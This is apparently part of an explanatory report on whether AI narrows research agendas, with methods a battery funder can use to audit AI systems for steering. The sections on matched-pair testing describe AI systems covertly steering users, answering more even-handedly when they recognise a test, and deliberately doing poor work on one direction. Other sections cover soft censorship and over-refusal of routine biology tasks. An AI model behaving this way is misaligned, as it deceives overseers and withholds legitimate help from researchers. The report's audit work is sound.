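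Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause. Scientists choose AI for problems that suit it, and those problems may have been close together before anyone applied AI to them. The work that cites an AI paper also covers a range 3.46% wider, on average, than the work that cites other papers. They use this to rule out one explanation, that AI papers lead to a narrower range of further work. The wider range could also mean that AI papers supply tools for many different purposes.

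A commenter from Google DeepMind, which developed the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, makes that argument on political scientist Henry Farrell's blog, Programmable Mutter. He also objects to the measurement. The classifier picks out papers that share technical terms, such as "neural network", and shared terms bring papers closer together in an embedding space, so the method might produce some of the narrowness. Another commenter complains that the study counts decades-old statistical techniques, such as principal component analysis, as AI. Principal component analysis is indeed among the most common techniques in the papers the classifier found.

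The objection about vocabulary is plausible, but nobody has shown how much of the 4.63% it explains. Researchers could test this by removing all mention of methods from the abstracts and measuring the distances again. Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) provide a partial check in *When AI Meets Science*. They covered 227 million works in all branches of scholarship, separated papers that use AI from those that only discuss it, and compared how the papers were distributed across topics instead of how far apart they were. They too found AI-based work concentrated in fewer topics. But like Hao and colleagues, they used data from OpenAlex, which assigns topics from titles and abstracts, so shared vocabulary could have affected both results.

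AlphaFold is the best-known counterexample to data pull. According to Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding*, the reach of AlphaFold 2 through direct and indirect citations was still growing at an increasing rate five years after its release, while the reach of other high-impact biology from the period levelled off. Citations are a loose measure of variety, since a thousand papers on the same question can all cite one tool. But the DeepMind commenter also cites a study, funded by his company, in which AlphaFold helped researchers work out the structures of proteins from less-studied areas. This makes it plausible that AI can open up neglected areas when it removes the obstacle that kept people out. For example, a system that predicted battery ageing from a week of tests might bring in researchers who now avoid the subject because each experiment takes years.

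Even real narrowing may do no harm. Marginal Revolution's *Claims about AI and science* (2026) calls the figures "quite context-specific" and points out that a contraction isn't necessarily bad. Hao and colleagues themselves accept that overlapping work can help replication and lead to practical solutions sooner. The simulation by Fazelpour and colleagues supports this view, since diversity fell most on the separable problems where common advice was useful.

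Most of the evidence concerns AI as a method of analysis, which is the more serious limitation for a funder worried about AI advice. Hao and colleagues date the generative AI era from 2023 and describe their results for it as preliminary.

A scientist who gets an idea from a chatbot and tests it with ordinary equipment will probably not mention AI in the abstract. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that those exploring research directions often ask ChatGPT to propose what to investigate. Abstracts also often omit AI analysis. Castro-Torres and colleagues checked about 350,000 papers from the journal *PLOS ONE* and found AI methods in 7.6% of the full texts but only 2.1% of the abstracts. The *Nature* study therefore provides some evidence about data pull but very little about convergence.

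### How varied AI agents' ideas are

Researchers can study convergence more easily by asking AI agents for ideas. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, collected 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, such as lithium-ion batteries, across 12 fields. Each agent started with five related papers and had to propose a research question and a method. Most could also search for other papers available at the time. Tang and Yang instructed the agents to propose novel ideas, and one set of instructions specified ideas "unlike anything seen before".

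Tang and Yang measured breadth as the mean pairwise cosine distance within each research area. It was 0.554 for the agents' ideas, 7.5% lower than the 0.599 for an equal number of human papers. The agents' ideas were less varied in every field except mathematics. They also stayed closer to the five original papers the agents started from, with an average distance of 0.322 from those papers' centroid, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five.

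The agents mostly proposed new methods for existing research questions. Only 10.5% of the ideas contained a research question not found in the five papers, while 90.4% contained a new method. A battery research agenda drafted this way might propose dozens of techniques for measuring the same ceramic.

In a third comparison, Tang and Yang measured how much of the research frontier the ideas covered, defining the frontier as the most frequent tenth of keywords in a field's papers the following year. The agents' ideas covered 28.5% of these keywords, and the human follow-up papers covered 36.5%. This is weaker evidence of narrowing, because the measure favors popular topics, so a set of good ideas about neglected problems would also score badly.

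Tang and Yang tested a single prompt and four agent frameworks (AI Scientist, ResearchAgent, Agent Laboratory and Co-Scientist) with five language models. Four were fairly small models that anyone can download (Llama-3.1-8B, Hermes-4-14B, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-35B), and the fifth was OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Developers have since released stronger models, so the exact figures are already dated, but the results give no reason to expect more varied ideas from a stronger model. GPT-5.4 had the largest shortfall in breadth, at 0.518 against 0.585 for the matching human papers, even though its ideas resembled papers that were cited about as often as human follow-up work. Breadth varied little between frameworks, from 0.541 to 0.570.

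The human baselines favour people in several ways. Each agent had to combine five papers, and a blend of five papers will tend to lie nearer the middle of a field than the papers themselves. The human follow-up papers needed to cite only one of the five, perhaps in passing, so some were bound to be far away. The agents also wrote to a common template, while the human texts came from thousands of authors and had already been through research and publication. A fairer test would give human specialists the same five papers and the same template.

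These problems make the size of the gap uncertain. They don't explain why so few ideas contained a new question, because an agent given five papers and told to be original was free to propose one. The small share of new questions may therefore matter more to a funder than the difference between 0.554 and 0.599.

### Whether distant ideas are worth having

A proposal can raise both embedding measures just by being unlike the others, whether or not it is any good. A proposal to coat electrodes with honey, for example, would be far from everything else in the battery portfolio. To see whether variety in AI ideas has any value, someone has to judge the ideas as well as measure how far apart they are.

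In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four areas of computing up to the end of 2025 and had them write research proposals. They compared the proposals with the papers that human researchers published in those areas in 2026. A language model summarised every document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model judged which headings matched between similar documents, and rarer matches counted for more. *Idea matching* was the weighted share of the human papers' content that also appeared in at least one proposal. *Idea diversity* was the share of a proposal's content that did not appear in any similar proposal in its group.

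Proposals could score almost the same as human papers on idea diversity but far lower on idea matching. In machine learning systems, one group of proposals from the model K2 Horizon had an idea diversity of 84.6%, close to the human papers' 85.0%. But the proposals matched only 1.3% of the content of the human papers, whereas the human papers matched 13.6% of each other's. Across all six models, idea matching averaged 18% of the human level. The agents came closest to people in the problems they chose and the reasons they gave, but they rarely arrived at the same approach or plan.

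Low matching could mean that the agents had found good ideas that people had overlooked. To check, Zhong and colleagues asked 11 reviewers to assess 192 documents without telling them which came from AI. Half were AI proposals and half were 2026 papers, and half of each group had a counterpart in the other. On a 100-point scale of expected success, the reviewers rated the proposals 15 points lower than the papers among documents with a counterpart, and 26 points lower among those without one. The reviewers therefore thought the AI ideas without a counterpart were the least likely to work.

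This is a reason to distrust distance as a measure of value, but it doesn't prove that unusual AI ideas are bad. The human papers had an advantage, since researchers seldom publish failed projects and nobody had tried the proposals. Reviewers also thought 86% of the proposals came from AI, which may have influenced their scores. Nobody has yet carried out the neglected ideas to see whether the reviewers were right. All four areas were in computing, where a team can often try an idea in days, whereas reviewers of battery proposals would have to predict results that take years.

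Matching human ideas is no better as a target. A system that reproduced exactly what the community was about to do would get an excellent score and add nothing to the diversity of research. If researchers had already converged on a few questions, a high score would show only that the system had converged on the same ones. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model in the study, matched the most human ideas and received the lowest ratings from reviewers. The study's newer models, released up to September 2026, didn't match more than the older ones. But most of the six were small or inexpensive versions, so the strongest systems might match more.

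### Reading the funder's own figures

Unlike any of these studies, the battery funder can have specialists read every project. Two specialists should sort the applications by topic without knowing which applicants used AI. They should label the question and the method separately, because the agents in Tang and Yang's study changed methods far more readily than questions. If the effective number of methods rises from 8 to 12 while the effective number of questions falls from 10 to 6, a single combined score might show no change.

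Even specialists will disagree about labels. When Castro-Torres and colleagues had people decide whether the methods in an abstract counted as AI, a simpler task than sorting by topic, the annotators agreed 75% of the time. The funder's two specialists should work independently, record how often they disagree, and then resolve the disagreements. If they disagree on 10 of the 40 projects, the funder can't conclude much from a shift of two or three projects.

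The labels can also help separate data pull from convergence. The staff could mark each topic that has a large public data set. If 16 of the 40 projects were on marked topics before AI came into use and 28 are now, data pull is the likely cause, and buying access to another company's model would do little about it. In ERR Novaator's report, the researcher Zhicheng Lin recommends building better data sets in areas where scientists have made little use of AI. For the funder, this might mean paying several laboratories to age cells under standard conditions and publish the results. If topics with and without data sets have shrunk alike, and applicants keep proposing the same few hypotheses, convergence is more likely. The staff could check by prompting applicants' AI systems for ideas and seeing whether they produce the same hypotheses.

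To decide whether the narrowing is harmful, the staff should list the topics that have disappeared and ask specialists which they would still fund. Some specialists should come from neighbouring fields, since people trained in the same laboratories may overlook the same things. Suppose eight topics have disappeared. If the specialists would fund none of them, the funder has probably lost only weak work. If they would fund three, the staff know which three to restore and can compare the cost of $500,000 a project with what the funder now buys with that money.

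All of these measures will miss small losses. Suppose the portfolio has nine topics with 4 projects each and two topics with 2 each, one of which tests whether a popular coating works at all. If those two projects disappear and the money goes to the other small topic, the effective number falls only from 10.7 to 10, which could easily happen by chance, even though nobody is testing the coating any more. The staff would have to test how an AI system responds to that line of inquiry to find out whether it contributed to the loss.

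## Testing whether a system steers away from one line of inquiry

Diversity measures record how spread out the projects are, but not which projects are there. If two projects on a new electrode binder replace the battery funder's two projects on whether the popular coating works, the effective number of topics stays the same, and the mean distance between projects may even rise. To test whether an AI system steers away from the missing line of inquiry, the staff therefore have to compare how much help it gives with that line and with a similar one.

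### Four reasons a system might neglect a direction

Suppose the system seldom suggests checking whether the coating works. This could have any of four causes, and each calls for a different response.

Under a *declared policy*, the developer has announced that it limits some kinds of help. The funder can read the policy and plan around it or ask for an exemption. *Bias from training data* arises when some kinds of work are scarce in the data the system learned from. For example, journals publish few reports of coatings that failed, so a system trained on journals will have seen few examples of researchers looking for failure. *Lack of ability* means the system does this kind of work badly, perhaps because it mishandles the statistics.

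*Deliberate hidden steering* means that somebody who controls the system has made it favour one direction without telling its users. For example, a company that sells the coating could offer laboratories a free research assistant with concealed instructions not to question the coating. This is the only cause that involves bad faith, but it isn't necessarily the most damaging, because a bias in the published record can affect every developer's system at once.

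### How selection misleads without false results

A funder who only checks the system's statements for errors can miss steering, because a community can reach a false conclusion even when every result it sees is genuine. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how this happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats.

In the late 1970s, cardiologists suspected that suppressing irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard tested drugs by whether patients died, which took years. Joel Morganroth and others tested whether the heartbeat became regular, which took only days or weeks, and the drugs looked good by that measure. Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker method. When one of them, Roger Winkle, found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts.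 The quicker method became standard, even among researchers without industry money. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth held the same views before and after the companies began to pay him. Holman and Bruner call this process *industrial selection*, because the companies changed which researchers prospered without changing anyone's mind. They added it to Zollman's simulation, in which twenty researchers compare no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time, with a drug that succeeds 45% of the time. Each researcher's method makes the options look somewhat better or worse than they are. Researchers occasionally leave, and each newcomer adopts the method of an existing researcher, most often a productive one. A company pays for extra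 trials by anyone whose method makes the drug look good enough.

Even modest company funding made the community much less likely to settle on the better option. It had this effect only when researchers used different methods, because otherwise the company had nothing to select. Diversity of methods therefore does not protect against this kind of bias, and in fact makes it possible. A public funder that supported the most productive researchers made the problem worse, since company money had helped to make them productive. Public funding helped when the funder ignored the company-funded trials in judging productivity.

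An AI system could select in the same way without paying anyone. If it gives better help to laboratories that improve the coating than to those that question it, the first group will publish more and train more students. A funder that ranks applicants by output will then also favor that group.

Selection can also affect which results people hear about. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulates tobacco companies' efforts to persuade the public that the evidence on smoking was uncertain. The simulated scientists test two options and share their results. Policy makers hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who sees every result but passes on only those that favour the worse option. Under many settings, the scientists come to believe correctly which option is better, while the policy makers become almost certain that the worse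 one is better.

The propagandist relies on honest studies that happen to favor the worse option. If the better option succeeds 55% of the time and each study has ten trials, about 26% of studies will find it succeeding less than half the time. With 100 trials per study, the share falls to about 13%. More scientists produce more misleading results, so adding scientists often made policy makers' beliefs worse when each policy maker still listened to the same number of scientists. Passing on other people's results could be more effective than paying for new studies, and it was cheaper and harder to detect. The studies that tobacco companies funded could also be sound. For example, the companies supported the asbestos researcher Wilhelm Hueper, who had convincingly established that asbestos causes lung cancer.

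An AI system that summarises the literature for the funder's staff is much like the propagandist, because it can draw on nearly all of that literature and its output determines what they read. The staff could check every citation in a summary and find no mistake, even if the selection of papers was skewed. A better check would be to draw 50 papers on the coating at random from a database and compare the share of unfavourable results with the share in the summary.

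### Audits of political refusals

The clearest evidence that AI systems treat matched requests differently comes from politics. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, such as organising a petition. They set each activity in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. They sent the requests to ten models, four from major Chinese developers and four from American ones.

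The four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests about China, 24.0% of those about a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those about an invented place. The requested activity was the same in each setting, so general caution can't explain the gap. The American models refused 22.9% of the requests about China and almost none of the others. The Chinese models refused requests for help organising more often than requests for help stating an opinion, even when the aim was to support the government.

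Comparing developers' overall refusal rates was much less informative. On a separate set of harmful requests, the gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political topics than for others. But when Liu and colleagues reassigned the "Chinese" and "American" labels in every possible way, 24% of the assignments produced a difference at least that large. The difference also disappeared when two of the American models were left out. A funder that only compared one system's refusal rate with another's could likewise be misled by its choice of systems.

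An audit should count more than refusals. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' answers neither refused nor helped, compared with 2% in English. Some of these answers sent the user to official channels, for instance. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, distinguish refusals from *soft censorship*, in which an answer omits or plays down something important. They asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in six languages and found both, mostly suited to the developer's domestic audience. An audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), found few outright refusals, but sensitive material in the model's intermediate reasoning was often missing from its final answer.

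Liu and colleagues partly separated the causes of the refusals by asking the Chinese models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. Three of the four complied, and those three recognised 95.2% of the requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. The Chinese models had refused 42% of such requests, so lack of ability doesn't explain the refusals. The experiment can't show whether the cause was regulation, training data or safety training that generalised too broadly.

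All of this concerns politics, and a model that refuses to help with a petition may still be even-handed about battery coatings. So the audits are useful to the funder mainly as a method.

### Declared limits on biology and cybersecurity

Developers openly restrict help with biology that could contribute to a weapon. *BioTIER* (2026) describes a choice between refusing broad areas of biology, which obstructs useful research, and permitting more, which may let dangerous information through. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) measured both kinds of mistake in 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it use tools. The systems refused a significant share of routine biology tasks and failed to recognise many concealed threats.

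The refusals depended more on the wording of a request than on the biology, so a system might refuse a harmless task that contained a suspicious word but miss a hazard hidden in a protein structure file. Refusal rates also varied widely between providers. A biologist who gets a refusal may therefore be able to get around it by rephrasing the request or switching providers, but a funder that doesn't know about the refusals will see only that fewer people propose work on the subject.

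Cybersecurity limits raise the same problem, because a laboratory that wants to know whether someone could tamper with a battery's charging software has to ask for much the same help as an attacker. To see whether a limit on explosives affects research on battery fires, the funder could ask the system for the same fire-safety experiment twice, once using the word "explosion" and once using "rapid gas release".

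A declared limit may be justified despite its drawbacks. *BioSecBench-Refusal* suggests that a platform for verified scientists need not follow the same standard as a public assistant, so the funder could try to arrange access to such a platform for its laboratories. If it can't, it should list the restricted topics and make sure that people propose work on them.

### How a slanted assistant affects its users

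Experiments on writing assistants suggest that people often don't notice hidden steering and correct for it, so researchers may not either. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to argue for one side, and it influenced the views they expressed in their writing and in a later survey.

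*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by members of the same group, including Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some received AI suggestions of about 24 words, which the experimenters had slanted in favour of testing. Their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote unaided. The shift occurred even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

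The other experiment involved 1,097 people and four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The researchers had recorded the participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how each person's opinion changed. Again, people who wrote with the assistant moved toward the position its suggestions favored, while people who wrote unaided did not. Most participants who saw slanted suggestions thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced. Telling people about the slant before or after they wrote didn't reduce its effect.

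Warnings may work better when a task has a right answer. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants sorted patterns of dark and light cells with a simulated AI system that was wrong about one type of pattern. In the second phase of one experiment, warned participants misclassified 15% of that type, unwarned participants misclassified 24%, and those who had worked without AI misclassified 6%. Choosing a research agenda seems closer to forming an opinion than to sorting patterns, since nobody can check the answer for years.

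*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the effect: people writing with AI spend less time coming up with ideas and more time evaluating the ones on the screen. A researcher working this way might reject a bad suggestion but is unlikely to notice that the system never suggested a particular line of inquiry.

These experiments measured short-term changes in ordinary people's opinions about public issues. Battery specialists know far more about coatings than most people know about fracking, so they may be harder to influence. The experimenters also introduced the slant themselves, so the results aren't evidence that any commercial product is slanted. But the results are a good reason not to rely on asking researchers whether their AI system is steering them.

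### Building a matched-pair test

A *matched-pair test* compares a system's answers to two requests that differ only in the direction of inquiry. For the coating, direction A could be the hypothesis that it makes cells fail sooner, and direction B that it makes them last longer. The same experiment can test both, so the two requests should be about equally hard. Comparing "lasts longer" with "makes no difference" would be a worse match, because ruling out a small effect takes many more cells than detecting a large one.

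A direction can disappear when someone chooses a project, carries it out or writes it up, so the staff should score all three stages:

- *Proposal.* They describe a small trial in which coated cells lasted either 10% longer or 10% less long than uncoated ones, and record whether the system recommends a follow-up.
- *Effort.* They ask for a full experimental plan and score it against a checklist they have written beforehand, covering the number of cells, the controls and the measurements.
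- *Reporting.* They supply finished data showing a benefit or an equally large harm, and record whether the summary states it plainly.

Each request should go to the same version of the system in a fresh session, so that one answer can't influence the other. Each scorer should see only one answer from each pair, and should not know which system produced it or which direction the staff suspect that system of neglecting. Scorers will usually be able to tell which direction an answer concerns, but a checklist reduces the influence of their own views about coatings. An AI system can do much of the scoring if people check a sample. Liu and colleagues used two AI reviewers and had people independently code 480 of the responses, and the two sets of judgments agreed closely.

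### Counting the pairs that disagree

Suppose the staff run 200 pairs for effort and mark each plan as adequate or inadequate.

| | B adequate | B inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| A adequate | 120 | 14 |
| A inadequate | 34 | 32 |

The 152 pairs with the same verdict for both directions provide no evidence of steering. In the other 48, the *discordant pairs*, the system did well in only one direction. If direction made no difference, these should split about evenly, but 34 favour B and 14 favour A.

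McNemar's test measures how unlikely that split would be if direction made no difference. The statistic is the square of the difference between the two counts, divided by their sum: (34 − 14)²/(34 + 14) = 400/48, or about 8.3. The probability of a value at least this high occurring by chance is about 0.004, or 0.006 by an exact calculation. This is strong evidence that direction made a difference, even allowing for the staff's three chances to find a gap, one at each stage.

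With the same proportions in only 50 pairs, the statistic would be a quarter as large, about 2.1, and the probability would rise to about 0.15. The staff shouldn't read that inconclusive result as evidence that the system is fair. If the true gap were as large as the one in the table, a test with 50 pairs would detect it less than a third of the time. Detecting it four times in five would take about 190 pairs.

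The staff should also look at the size of the gap. The system produced adequate plans for 77% of the B requests and 67% of the A requests, a difference of 10 percentage points with a margin of error of about 7 either way. Even a gap of this size can add up over several stages of research. If the system favored B by the same ratio in proposing and reporting, and the three stages were independent, direction A would get through all of them about a third less often than direction B.

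These calculations assume that the pairs are independent, but 200 pairs about ten coatings are not, because whatever the system has learned about one coating affects all 20 pairs about it. The staff should use many coatings with a few pairs for each, or analyse the results by coating. Liu and colleagues adjusted their margins of error by topic because their 216 requests covered only 18.

### Interpreting a gap

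A gap may mean only that the pairs were unequal. If hundreds of papers report that the coating helps, a good specialist would also be more sceptical of a small trial in which it did harm. To check for this, the staff could give some of the pairs to specialists who work without AI. If the specialists produce the same gap, the system is probably reflecting the state of the evidence or the difficulty of the task. The staff could also include pairs about invented coatings, much as Liu and colleagues used invented places. If the gap persists with these, it can't be due to what the system has learned about a particular product.

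Once the staff have ruled out unequal pairs, they can look for the cause. They should check the developer's published policies, then ask the system to judge specialists' plans for direction A, some of them flawed. If it finds the flaws but still writes poor plans of its own, it probably understands the subject well enough to write better ones. They could then give it the missing literature, such as unpublished reports of failed coatings. If the gap closes, training data is the likely cause. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) uses a similar approach to distinguish safety rules from censorship, removing the political content from requests and measuring whether refusals fall. A gap that remains after these checks would be consistent with hidden steering but wouldn't prove it, because the staff can observe only what the system does. They could reasonably stop using the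 system for that subject without knowing who or what was responsible.

The test covers only the directions somebody thought to include. The staff could find more in applications from before AI came into use and in the list of topics that have since disappeared, and people reviewing the agenda for omissions may suggest others. The staff should also choose some directions at random from a textbook's table of contents, because their own suspicions may have the same gaps as the system's advice.

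A system that can recognise a test may answer it more even-handedly than real requests. Two hundred tidy requests about coatings in one afternoon would be easy to recognise as a test. The staff could instead take the wording from real applications and spread the pairs over several weeks of ordinary work. They should also compare the results with what the system has already told applicants, if the laboratories have kept those records. Even then, a research agent might do deliberately poor work on one line of inquiry without anyone noticing. The staff should repeat the test after each update, because the new version may behave differently.

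## Using several independently developed AI systems

If tests show that an AI system neglects a line of inquiry, the battery funder's staff may want to add a system from another company. A second system can make up for the first one's gaps and mistakes, but only if the two go wrong on different cases. Decades ago, software engineers hoped to make critical programs safer in a similar way, by having separate teams write the same program, running all the versions and taking a vote. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this by running 27 versions on a million test cases. Students at two universities had written the versions independently from one specification. The programs were individually very reliable, but they failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Students who had never conferred made equivalent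 mistakes on the harder parts of the problem.

### What two systems can have in common

The students shared a specification and some training, but AI systems can share much more. Each system starts as a *base model*, which developers train on a vast body of text. They then tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, a step called post-training. A finished product may also search the literature and follow instructions written by its owner or user.

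| What should differ | What goes wrong if it doesn't | How the staff can check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Every system repeats the same inflated conductivity value | Ask about published results that specialists know to be wrong |
| Base model | Two products are the same model under different names | Ask the vendors in writing, and compare wrong answers |
| Post-training | Systems favour the same familiar ideas | Compare their answers to open-ended questions |
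| Retrieval sources | Every system reads the same 20 papers | Compare the papers each one cites |
| Instructions | One prompt points every system the same way | Have different people write the prompts |
| Owner | One company's rules or interests affect every answer | Look up ownership, and run matched-pair tests on each system |

Training data are the hardest thing to vary between AI systems. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points out that many leading models may draw on overlapping collections of web text, such as the public archive Common Crawl. The overlap is probably worse in a specialised field such as solid electrolytes, where there is only one published literature to train on.

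Post-training the same base model in different ways is unlikely to add much diversity. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, taught a small base model to write metaphors, using examples that avoided the subjects they planned to test. When asked for a metaphor about time, the model tended to choose a river. After they added one training example that compared time to a sandwich, the model still chose a river 48% of the time and did not pick up the sandwich comparison. It learned implausible comparisons only when the training data repeated them five to seven times. They conclude that post-training reveals and amplifies preferences the base model already has. Human raters' liking for the familiar may therefore explain less of the convergence between systems than critics often assume, although the study tested only metaphors on five subjects, which are very different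 from research agendas.

A vendor may not disclose which base model its product uses, but the product's wrong answers can reveal it when they match another model's, because a question usually has several possible wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared a Google model, text-unicorn, with Writer's Palmyra X V3. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on 99.87% of those they chose the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

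The staff could run a similar check with multiple-choice questions on electrochemistry. They could use the measure from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), which takes the questions that at least one of two models gets wrong and calculates the share on which both give the same wrong answer. A score near 100% suggests a common origin. A moderate score is weak evidence either way, because related models can behave differently. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) arranged 32 models by the similarity of their answers, and only 21 had a member of their own family as their nearest neighbour.

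Distillation, or training one model on another's output, can also hide a common origin. The new model may have a different name, owner and design but still have learned its habits from the old one. Alex Cloud and colleagues ran the teacher-and-student experiment with number sequences that Bisht and colleagues cite, and called this hidden transfer *subliminal learning*. It depended on the two models starting from the same or a closely matched base model, and generally failed when the base models differed. A different base model therefore protects against subliminal learning, but not against ordinary copying. If the teacher's text overstates how well a ceramic conducts, any student trained on that text can learn the error. The staff should ask vendors which base model they used and whether they trained on other models' output.

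### How much each added system is worth

*Error correlation* is the degree to which two systems err on the same cases more often than they would by chance. Suppose specialists have established whether each of 100 claims about electrolytes is true, and two systems each misjudge 20 of them. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 4. If they are both wrong on 12, the correlation is (0.12 − 0.2²)/(0.2 × 0.8), or 0.5. The correlation would be 0 if the errors were independent and 1 if both systems misjudged exactly the same claims.

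Correlation makes a panel of systems worth less than its size suggests. Suppose n systems each have the same probability p of being wrong, and every pair has error correlation r. The average of their errors has a variance of p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m independent systems it would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of independent systems:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between systems, r, is 0.5, five systems are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and ten are equivalent to about 1.8. No number of systems can be equivalent to more than 1/r independent ones, which is 2 in this case. Asking one system repeatedly runs into the same limit. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from a single model were equivalent to between one and two independent ratings.

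The formula describes how precisely a panel's average is known. For a research agenda, the staff also need to know the chance that every system misses the same thing. Suppose each of five systems omits 30% of worthwhile directions. If the omissions were independent, all five would miss a given direction only 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). Now suppose that 20 of the 30 percentage points have a common cause, perhaps that journals have published almost nothing on those directions. All five systems will miss them, so about 20% of worthwhile directions will go unseen. Adding a second system reduces the share missed from 30% to about 21%, and adding the other three reduces it by only about one more point.

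Kim and colleagues found something similar when they simulated a job market using real résumés. Each firm ranked the applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and some research questions that every system leaves out will not be worth pursuing. But an applicant whom the models wrongly marked down would have gained little from applying to more firms.

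### How strongly errors correlate in practice

Kim and colleagues also provide the broadest evidence on shared error. In one public set of multiple-choice results, covering 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. In another set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. These baselines assume that all wrong options are equally tempting, which is seldom true of a well-written test, so human candidates would probably also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. The 60% is not an error correlation, so it can't be used in the formula for the effective number.

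More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Two good models agree mostly because both are right, so their raw agreement doesn't show whether they share errors. If two models err independently and are each right 90% of the time, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also finds that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable.

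Their work also gives a reason not to have one AI system grade another's proposals. The models they used as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model did better, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

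Several papers from 2026 estimate the effective number of independent systems in a panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three recent leading systems from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three older systems forecast the answers to 568 questions.

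| Source | Panel | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Three leading systems from three companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Six leading systems and five small open-weight ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. At a correlation of 0.2, five people would be equivalent to 2.8 independent forecasters, which is more than any number of AI systems could provide at a correlation of 0.56.

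Choosing systems from different companies seems to help only slightly. In Kim and colleagues' data, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 7 percentage points on one set and 2 on the other. Hossain and colleagues found no such gap among the leading systems. The average correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on estimating unfamiliar quantities and found no detectable difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs.

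Mixing strong and weak systems made more difference. The errors of leading systems and those of small open-weight models, which anyone can download, had an average correlation of only 0.07. This is partly because the errors of a model that gets a third of questions wrong can't closely match those of one that gets a twelfth wrong. The extra independence didn't always improve the verdict. On one data set, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading systems alone. On another, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% compared with 68.0%. A higher effective number helps only if the added systems are good enough for the task.

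Some of the correlation among the best systems could come from errors in the answer key. Suppose two systems are independent and each is wrong 5% of the time, but 3% of the reference answers are also wrong. Whenever both systems are right and the key is wrong, they appear to fail together, which alone would produce an apparent correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the key hardly changed their estimate, but they ran this check on five weaker models, each prompted in two ways. Those models make so many real errors that mistakes in the key would have little effect. The figure of 0.56 may therefore be too high.

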